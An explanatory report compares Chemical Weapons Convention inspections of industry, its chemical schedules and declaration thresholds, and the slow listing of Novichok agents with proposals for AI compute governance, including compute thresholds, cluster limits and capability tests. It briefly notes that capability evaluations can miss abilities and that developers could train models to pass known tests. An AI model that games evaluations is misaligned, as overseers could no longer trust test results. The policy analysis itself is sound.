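# Chemical Weapons Convention inspections of private industry as a model for AI

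## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention ask of private industry, and why is it compared with AI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty that bans a class of weapons and has international inspectors visit commercial factories to check compliance. Countries that join may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that owned any had to destroy them under international supervision. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It now binds 193 countries, called States Parties. Four members of the United Nations have not joined. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

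Much of the early work under the convention was destroying existing chemical weapons. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Some old weapons remain, such as the munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Otherwise, the work is increasingly to prevent anyone from making chemical weapons again, and this involves private industry.

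The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Convention through three bodies. Every State Party has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which sets policy and elects the Executive Council. The Council's 41 member governments supervise the work between Conference sessions and consider doubts about compliance. The treaty spreads Council seats across the world's regions and favours countries with large chemical industries. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under a Director-General.

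The treaty binds governments. Each government must write the treaty's duties into its own law and set up a National Authority, the office that collects information from companies and deals with the OPCW. Companies therefore answer to their own governments, even during OPCW inspections, and the OPCW cannot fine them or close their plants.

### Why a weapons treaty reaches into factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry as well as arsenals and army laboratories because civilian manufacturers handle many of the chemicals used as weapons or to make them. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in inks and also a raw material for mustard agent. Triethanolamine is used in detergents and toiletries, but it can also be used to make nitrogen mustard. Manufacturers now use large amounts of phosgene, the deadliest chemical weapon of the First World War, to make pesticides and pharmaceuticals.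 A government that wanted a new arsenal could buy such chemicals or divert them from a plant that already makes them for legitimate purposes.

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, because outlawing the chemicals themselves would have crippled the chemical industry. Under this definition, known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical that can be used to make a toxic one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the Convention permits. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. The Convention defines "toxic" broadly, to cover any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm.

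The criterion applies even to chemicals that are on none of the Convention's lists, such as chlorine. A waterworks may keep as much chlorine as it needs, but a government that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the stated purpose, and this second condition may matter more for inspection. Inspectors can't observe intentions, but they can notice that a plant holds forty tonnes of a chemical and has customers for only two.

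Under Article VI of the Convention, which relies on this definition, States Parties keep the right to make, buy, trade and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and in return they accept declarations and inspections. A declaration is the yearly report on chemicals and plants that a State Party sends to the OPCW. Companies contribute by keeping records and reporting them to the National Authority. A company may also have to admit inspectors to its plant site, the declared area under one operator that they are entitled to visit. During an inspection, it may protect confidential business information, meaning commercial secrets that the inspectors do not need for their check. The company also faces limits on what it may sell to countries outside the treaty.

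The burden on a firm depends on what it makes. The Convention sorts chemicals into three Schedules by danger and commercial use, and a further category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in large quantities. The great majority of inspections are routine, which means that inspectors make a planned visit to a declared site to check its declaration, without any accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one State Party demands because it suspects another of breaking the treaty.

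### The computing behind AI

The comparison with AI rests on the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on a mass of examples. The work runs on thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. The trained model is a file. Running it to answer a question or write a piece of software takes far less computing per request than training does, although millions of requests add up. The same chips can often be used for both training and running models.

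Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total that goes into a model is its training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures the speed of a group of machines in operations per second. The paper cites 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals use for a training run, and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster of chips. At that speed, the run would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters work well below their rated speed, so a large facility would more realistically reach 10^25 FLOP in a few days.

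A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and so did a former US executive order. Such thresholds appeal to regulators because they can count computation before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

It is less clear than in chemistry who would have to do the counting, because the company that owns the machines is often not the one that trains the model. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, may rent computing from a cloud provider's data centres, though some firms are both. The provider knows how many chips it has, how much power they draw and who pays the bill, but it need not know what the customer is computing. The developer knows that, but may not own a data centre. In a chemical plant, a single operator usually has both kinds of knowledge.

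Renting also lets a customer in one country use chips in another without the chips crossing a border. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the new limits extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

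### Who has proposed borrowing from the Convention

In both AI and chemistry, private companies own most of the equipment and have legitimate uses for nearly all of it. That is why the Convention extends inspections to private factories. The OPCW has inspected commercial firms for decades, which makes it an attractive precedent for AI, though a cluster of chips has a far wider range of uses than a chemical reactor.

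Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons for AI in five arrangements for technologies with both civil and military uses. They studied the OPCW; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms; the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls; and the Biological Weapons Convention. They would take two things in particular from the OPCW, its power to inspect and its incentive for countries to join. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry in its member states, and an AI agreement could likewise share safe applications of the technology.

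Their main evidence for inspection is the contrast with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran a programme in breach of that treaty until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying compliance, partly to protect proprietary information. The chemical treaty had to overcome the same objection.

The contrast is real, but Wasil and colleagues overstate the case for inspection when they call inspection powers "vital". Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with the OPCW's inspections, and the other members responded by suspending some of its rights. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors went in afterwards and found the violations. Judging by these cases, inspection seems most useful as an agreed way to establish the facts once somebody has a reason to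 look. It falls well short of guaranteeing that inspectors will find a hidden programme by themselves.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more drastic measure, a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above an agreed threshold. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Limits built into chips would make oversized runs difficult. A global registry would track chips and components from the factory to the user, and sellers would have to verify who their customers are. Export controls and production quotas would restrict the supply. They cite the Convention as an inspiration, alongside the nuclear non-proliferation regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and concede that the political will and some of the technology do not yet exist.

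Proposals to pause AI training most resemble the chemical system in their plans for verification, which include audits of the supply chain and reviews of computing logs. The pause itself is less similar, because Article VI lets companies make most chemicals in any amount for peaceful purposes, and inspectors check only that the purposes are peaceful. A cap on training regardless of purpose is closer to the Convention's rules for Schedule 1, the list that includes nerve agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. An AI agreement based on the Convention could therefore be permissive or strict. Someone who only wants to know who is training what could copy the declarations and visits without accepting a cap.

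### Where the diplomacy stands

No treaty gives anyone the right to inspect an AI company. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has produced a binding convention on AI, but its aim is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's own members. Two years later only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), although the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and got them in under four years.

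The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue it. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but in mid-November it was not yet working and officials were relying on direct contact instead (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

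Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing.

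Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This was the most definite outcome of the talks, but no written statement from them contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is therefore very different from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a written treaty that uses inspections to check compliance.

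Few observers expect an arms control treaty for AI soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even the more modest US-China incident channel would need some of the arrangements that chemical companies already know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on which reports to share. These steps would create a duty on companies to report, a government office to receive the reports, and a threshold for sending them abroad, without requiring foreign inspectors.

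## How are chemicals sorted into schedules, and what could be sorted in AI?

The Convention's three Schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the Schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. The general purpose criterion determines whether a chemical, listed or not, is a weapon.

### What puts a chemical on a list

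Under the annex, governments must consider how toxic a chemical is, whether anyone has made or used it as a weapon, how close it is to a finished weapon in the production route, and how much industry uses it.

Sarin, a nerve agent, is on Schedule 1 because governments have stockpiled and used it, tiny doses kill, and industry has no need of it. A less notorious chemical can qualify for the same list if its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent and it probably behaves the same way, or if it is only one production step away from such an agent.

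Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent and mustard gas precursor, is on Schedule 2. This schedule covers chemicals that are toxic enough to serve as weapons, or important in making them, and that industry does not produce in large quantities. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which has similar criteria but includes chemicals made in large commercial quantities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which the US Commerce Department provides for American firms, describes the schedules as a rough ranking by commercial use. Phosgene, for example, is in Schedule 3 because of its commercial use, though its record in the First World War would qualify it for Schedule 1 if history decided the matter. Placing it in Schedule 1 would have limited each country to one tonne and closed the factories that depend on it.

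The annex sorts chemicals by written criteria, without scores or weights. Its wording on toxicity is nearly the same for each list, except that a chemical's properties "would" enable its use as a weapon on Schedule 1, "could" on Schedule 2 and "might" on Schedule 3. Reasonable chemists could disagree about a borderline case, but once a chemical is listed, a laboratory can tell from a sample whether a drum contains it. States Parties declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of the National Authority CWC, India's office for the treaty. Each has its own index entry. An AI model, by contrast, has no structural formula to look up, and its developer can change it every week without changing its name.

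### Plants that could make something else

The schedules alone would miss a factory that makes only harmless, unlisted chemicals on equipment that could make dangerous ones. The Convention therefore also covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), in effect a fourth class. In guidance for British firms, the UK government (2016) says these facilities are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities".

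A plant site belongs to this class if it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted "discrete organic chemicals" by synthesis in the previous year. These are, roughly, carbon compounds with a definite structure. The limit is 30 tonnes for a plant's output of any one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard agent contains sulfur, so staff who already work with these elements would have less to learn to make such weapons. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt.

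According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the negotiators delayed inspections for this class until the fourth year of the treaty, unless governments decided otherwise. Governments then had to review the rules in light of experience.

Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) may be the most useful of the four classes as a model for AI. Like an OCPF, a large data centre is of interest because of what its owner or a customer could do with it, even if its current work is innocent.

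### How much is enough to count

The Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes with the treaty, sets two annual amounts for most classes. A country must declare any site that exceeds the lower amount, and a site that exceeds the higher amount is also open to routine inspection.

| Class | Example | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred entry | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
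| Schedule 2, part A, other entries | Amiton, a nerve agent once sold as a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, unlisted organic chemicals in total | Aspirin | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, at one plant | Saccharin | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

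The Schedule 1 line is a simplification, because the 100 g allowance applies only to laboratories doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work. A facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, must declare any amount. So must the single small-scale facility where a country may do its main Schedule 1 production.

The activities that count towards the total also vary by schedule. For Schedule 2, a site must add up what it produced, processed or consumed, and it is covered if the total passed the threshold in any one of the past three years. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a factory that buys 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and uses all of it does not have to declare a plant site under that schedule.

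The gap between the two columns is uneven. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide to the Schedule 2 form, says that the declaration amounts for Schedule 2 are a tenth of the inspection amounts. The OPCW therefore knows about many sites that are too small to inspect. An AI agreement could easily copy this by setting a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for inspection, but deciding what to measure is harder.

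### Training compute

Legislators have most often chosen training compute as the measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and puts extra duties on its developer. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in their frontier model laws. California also sorts by revenue, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

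Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with much lower limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft has three compute thresholds:

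- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, further training of a model that predates the treaty would be illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, any training run would be illegal, apart from authorised exceptions.

A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would violate MIRI's draft, but it would fall below the threshold for the EU's presumption and be one-fiftieth of the threshold in California's law. Measuring compute can't settle this disagreement, which is about how dangerous AI is and what the law should do about it. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

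Compute is at least fairly easy to check. The developer can count the operations, and a cloud provider can calculate an upper limit from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the rental, without reading the customer's code. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Some counting rules still need to be settled, because chips work faster with less precise numbers, so the same run can give different totals depending on how its operations are counted. MIRI's draft counts either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

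Compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues reasonably call it a key determinant of a large model's capabilities, but better methods keep reducing the amount needed, whereas a tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1993. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, and a threshold of 10^25 would miss it unless somebody lowered the threshold.

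Compute also doesn't indicate a model's purpose. A weather model and a model for breaking into computers could use the same number of operations. A compute threshold is like a tonnage threshold with no list of substances, which again makes it closer to the OCPF rules than to the schedules.

### Dangerous capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to measure the danger directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing its capabilities after training is too late to stop the training run, although the results can still affect whether the developer releases the model or how well it guards the model's weights.

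Frontier developers already sort models this way. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI applies these two levels separately to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes thresholds for help with novel chemical or biological weapons and for automating AI research. Both companies' thresholds are AI's closest equivalent to the Convention's toxicity criterion, since they concern harm directly.

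The evidence behind AI companies' capability levels is much less settled than toxicology. Testers give a model dangerous or closely related tasks and see how far it gets. A poor result may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't give it the right tools and instructions. The developer has the best access to the model but also the strongest interest in the result. Outside testers need access to the model, enough time and sometimes secret knowledge about weapons. Companies also define their own levels, so a "High" model at one firm has no exact equivalent at another. A treaty would need one set of tests that governments accepted, with parts kept secret so that developers could not train models to pass.

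### Size of the cluster

A regulator could sort computing hardware instead of models. MIRI's draft also does this. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

The Convention offers a precedent for limiting equipment. At a country's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined capacity of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can check these limits with a tape measure, and they make large-scale production impractical regardless of the operator's intentions.

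Clusters are likewise easier for outsiders to check than training runs or capabilities, because large ones need buildings, power lines and large chip orders. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their own limit of 16 chips is well within that last range. They accept that somebody could reach 10^22 FLOP on an undeclared cluster of that size, but think that a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would be somewhat impractical because it would take two years. They did not set the limit lower partly because it would be even harder to enforce.

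An owner might also divide a cluster to stay below the limit. The draft therefore counts chips together if they are in the same place, work on the same job or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. It also limits their combined memory, to make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites. A chemical company would have to build another plant to split its production, whereas a computing job can be split partly through software.

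Cluster size doesn't show what a cluster is used for, which could as easily be a climate simulation as a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controlling the operation of clusters as well as their ownership, so that above a set threshold only authorised people or automated mechanisms could run a data-centre-scale cluster. This is much more than the Convention requires of an OCPF, which can operate without the OPCW's permission.

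### Type of use

Sorting by use would be closest to the general purpose criterion. The EU's AI Act does some of this by banning certain practices, such as social scoring, and setting stricter rules for uses such as hiring. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even for training runs above the ban's threshold.

Sorting AI systems by use works well when a system has one job. A model that reads X-rays is medical, and an inspector could confirm that from its training data. A chatbot may help both a nurse and a fraudster, and its developer did not choose one use over the other. The company that deploys a model knows the intended use and can monitor some of the actual use. A cloud provider often knows only what its customer has told it. If the developer publishes the model's file for anyone to download, nobody can know all the uses.

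Chemical inspectors can check whether a plant's stocks match its stated purpose. General-purpose AI has no obvious quantity that fits one use and not another, and a developer could truthfully describe the purpose of almost any large training run as a "general assistant". Asking about use would still be worthwhile for specialised systems.

### Four cases in a three-tier scheme

Suppose an AI agreement combined the two measures that outsiders can check best. Tier 1 would cover training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Tier 2 those above 10^25. Tier 3, like the OCPF class, would cover any cluster that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, whatever it was used for. If one H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, the rate used in MIRI's calculation, the Tier 3 threshold would be about 1,300 chips. The four cases below are invented, but their sizes are plausible.

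| Case | Assumed size | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 35 days on 100,000 chips | 1 |
| Mid-sized commercial model | 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 93 days on 1,000 chips | None |
| Rented cluster | 4,000 chips for 20 days, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 |
| University cluster | 1,000 chips, shared by many laboratories | None |

The frontier run is easy to classify, but the case is harder when another company trains the finished model for a further 10^24 FLOP. If the rule counts all the compute used to train the model, a small firm would have the same duties as a very large one. If it counts only the new training, somebody could specialise one of the world's strongest models for a dangerous task without entering any tier. MIRI's separate limit for further training is meant to address this.

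The mid-sized model is in no tier, but that could depend on which computation is counted. Its developer may have used another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to run a different model that wrote practice examples for it. Counting that work would bring the total just above 10^25 FLOP and put the model in Tier 2. Efficiency gains also affect which models fall in a tier. If efficiency triples each year, as estimated, a model with the same performance would have needed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier, well inside Tier 2.

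The customer renting the cluster could move to a second provider and rent another 4,000 chips for ten days to finish the job. The whole run would then exceed 10^25 FLOP, but neither provider would have sold enough computing to notice, so only the customer would know that the run belonged in Tier 2.

The university would enter Tier 3 by buying 400 more chips, even if no project ever had the whole machine to itself. The threshold also depends heavily on the choice of 90 days. A 30-day limit would put it at about 3,900 chips, and the university could expand a great deal before reaching Tier 3. A one-year limit would put it at about 320, and the university would already be in Tier 3. The university has about sixty times the threshold in MIRI's 16-chip rule.

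Chemical thresholds are also arbitrary, since a plant does not become dangerous between 199 and 201 tonnes, but the parties to the Convention can at least agree on what to weigh. Parties to an AI agreement would first have to decide whether to count the latest training run, the earlier models it built on, the customer's total or the building's capacity, and each choice gives a different answer.

### Is there a Schedule 1 for AI?

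Schedule 1 can be strict because its chemicals have little or no peaceful use. The exceptions for research, medicine and protection involve small amounts, and no site other than the main small-scale facility may make more than 10 kg a year. A similarly strict class for AI would have to cover something that almost nobody wants for legitimate reasons.

Very large training runs don't fit the criteria for Schedule 1, which covers dangerous chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed their 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025, and people use many of them for ordinary work. MIRI's case for banning new models above the limit may be good, but it depends on a different argument, that the danger is extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

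Superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, is an imperfect candidate too. The draft would postpone superintelligence only until it is safe, which implies that it could have a use. The definition also gives inspectors nothing to look for in advance. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so in practice it sorts training by compute thresholds.

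The closest AI match to a Schedule 1 chemical is a model deliberately trained to help make mass-casualty weapons. Its few legitimate users would mainly be people testing safeguards, much like the defence laboratories that make small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment. Governments could agree to ban such models and license the exceptions. But the models would be hard to find, because adapting an existing model can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, far below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary companies.

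## What happens when the lists fall behind the science?

Chemists can invent toxic compounds faster than governments can agree to list them. The Convention allows governments to change the schedules without rewriting the treaty, and its general purpose criterion prohibits any toxic chemical as a weapon, even before it is listed. The schedules stayed the same from 1997 until 2020, when governments added a group of nerve agents that they had known about for decades.

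### How governments change a schedule

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. Under Article XV, a third of the States Parties must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all States Parties must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure, which needs no ratification:

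1. A State Party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it to the others.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would do to the treaty and its operation.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. States Parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If any State Party objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
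6. The Director-General notifies governments of an approved change, which takes effect 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

If nobody objects, this takes about a year. An objection delays the decision until the next annual Conference, which can override the objection by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.

### Why nobody listed the Novichoks

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in the Russian press in the early 1990s. He published chemical structures in his 2008 book *State Secrets*.

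Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). They wanted to protect their intelligence sources and feared that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help other countries make them. A schedule entry has to identify a chemical precisely enough for a laboratory to recognise it, so a would-be weapon maker can also learn from it which molecules are worth trying.

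Secrecy then made Novichok agents harder to list. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, looked into them in 2011. Kelle (2022), a former OPCW policy officer, explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the published structures were inconsistent and nobody had verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, and that this was still largely true in 2018. Governments with better information were not sharing it with the scientists.

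### From Salisbury to the schedules

On 4 March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle and later died.

Several governments called for a change to the schedules within weeks, and in April Russia itself recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft. Kelle points out that the governments calling for a change had not fully understood that a State Party had to request it formally. None did until October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a request. The dates below come mainly from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI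 Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three governments submit their proposal | 226 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates it | 285 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends adoption | 316 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 401 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the change | 633 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies governments | 646 |
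| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 826 |
| 2 October 2020 | First declarations fall due | 943 |

The joint proposal covered two broad families of chemicals. Kelle calculates that they include about 300 billion possible structures, not counting certain ring-shaped variations. This breadth makes it hard to evade the list by altering a molecule slightly. Russia and other critics objected that some of these chemicals might not be very toxic, and that two families might still be too few.

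Russia submitted a rival five-part proposal on 29 November 2018, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Two parts covered small portions of the families in the joint proposal. A third added one more Novichok, and a fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The Director-General found that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council rejected the whole package in February 2019.

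Russia then objected to the Council's approval of the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia wanted to merge them, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed fifth part of its proposal, and in November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. This added the sponsors' broad families of chemicals to the lists, along with the carbamates Russia had proposed, which American scientists had once studied.

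Even after the change took effect, the OPCW had to wait for information. A country with an undeclared facility already working with the newly listed chemicals had until 2 October 2020 to declare it, and reports on work done during 2020 were not due until 31 March 2021. National law may have added more delay. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes entered into force for Canada, one of the sponsors.

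Long notice can also help a country with something to hide. Costanzi and Koblentz note that governments did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok work began. Russia's stated reason was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. But if it completed the demolition before June 2020, it would also have avoided any new duty to declare the site.

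The new entries were soon out of date. In August 2020, little more than two months after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. It combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched none of them. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

### Two tests of the general purpose criterion

Under the general purpose criterion, the attacks in Salisbury and on Navalny were violations no matter who carried them out. Two later disputes show how far the criterion's protection extends.

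The first concerned police use. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Some chemicals of this type, such as fentanyl, are useful medicines when a doctor controls the dose, but it is very hard to give everyone in a crowded room a safe dose through the air. The United States feared that governments would use the Convention's exemption for law enforcement to hide weapons work.

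In December 2021 the Conference voted 85 to 10 to adopt OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which states that spreading these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law enforcement exemption. To close the gap, the Conference interpreted the general purpose criterion instead of amending the schedules, and the decision lists no chemicals. The Conference also asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the science under review.

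While the decision was still a draft, Russia objected in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) that nobody could tell which chemicals the ban covered, so each government would apply it differently and could accuse others of violations. Russia also argued that the decision would create new duties, which should require an amendment and ratification. After the vote, its envoy told TASS that about 10,000 substances might fall under the ban, many of them used in farming and medicine. The State of Palestine (2021) supported the aim but abstained over how the Conference was pursuing it.

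Russia's warning about industry is unconvincing because the decision applies only to law enforcement. Other permitted uses are unaffected, so a company that makes anaesthetics can carry on as before. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Without a list, customs officers and National Authorities cannot easily identify the chemicals concerned, and governments have to rely on one another's good faith.

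The second dispute was over epibatidine, a toxin from a South and Central American frog. On 14 February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom said, based on samples from Navalny's remains, that it had killed him in a Russian prison two years earlier. Epibatidine is more toxic than VX, a nerve agent on Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Chemists have been able to synthesise it since the 1990s. They hoped to turn it into a painkiller but gave up because the safe dose was too close to the lethal one.

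The Director-General answered the legal question without saying whether the five governments were right. He said that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is use of a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from a frog or a laboratory. This rule applied without any amendment to the schedules.

The general purpose criterion can therefore prohibit a new weapon from the day somebody invents it, but it doesn't make the weapon subject to declarations and routine inspections. A laboratory that makes a few grams of an unlisted poison has nothing to declare under the schedules, and the amount is far too small to fall under the rules on other chemical production facilities. Another country can demand a challenge inspection, but only if it already suspects a violation. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) calls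 the development of toxic chemicals outside verification "a new factor of risk" and urges governments to address it.

### The same 27 months in AI

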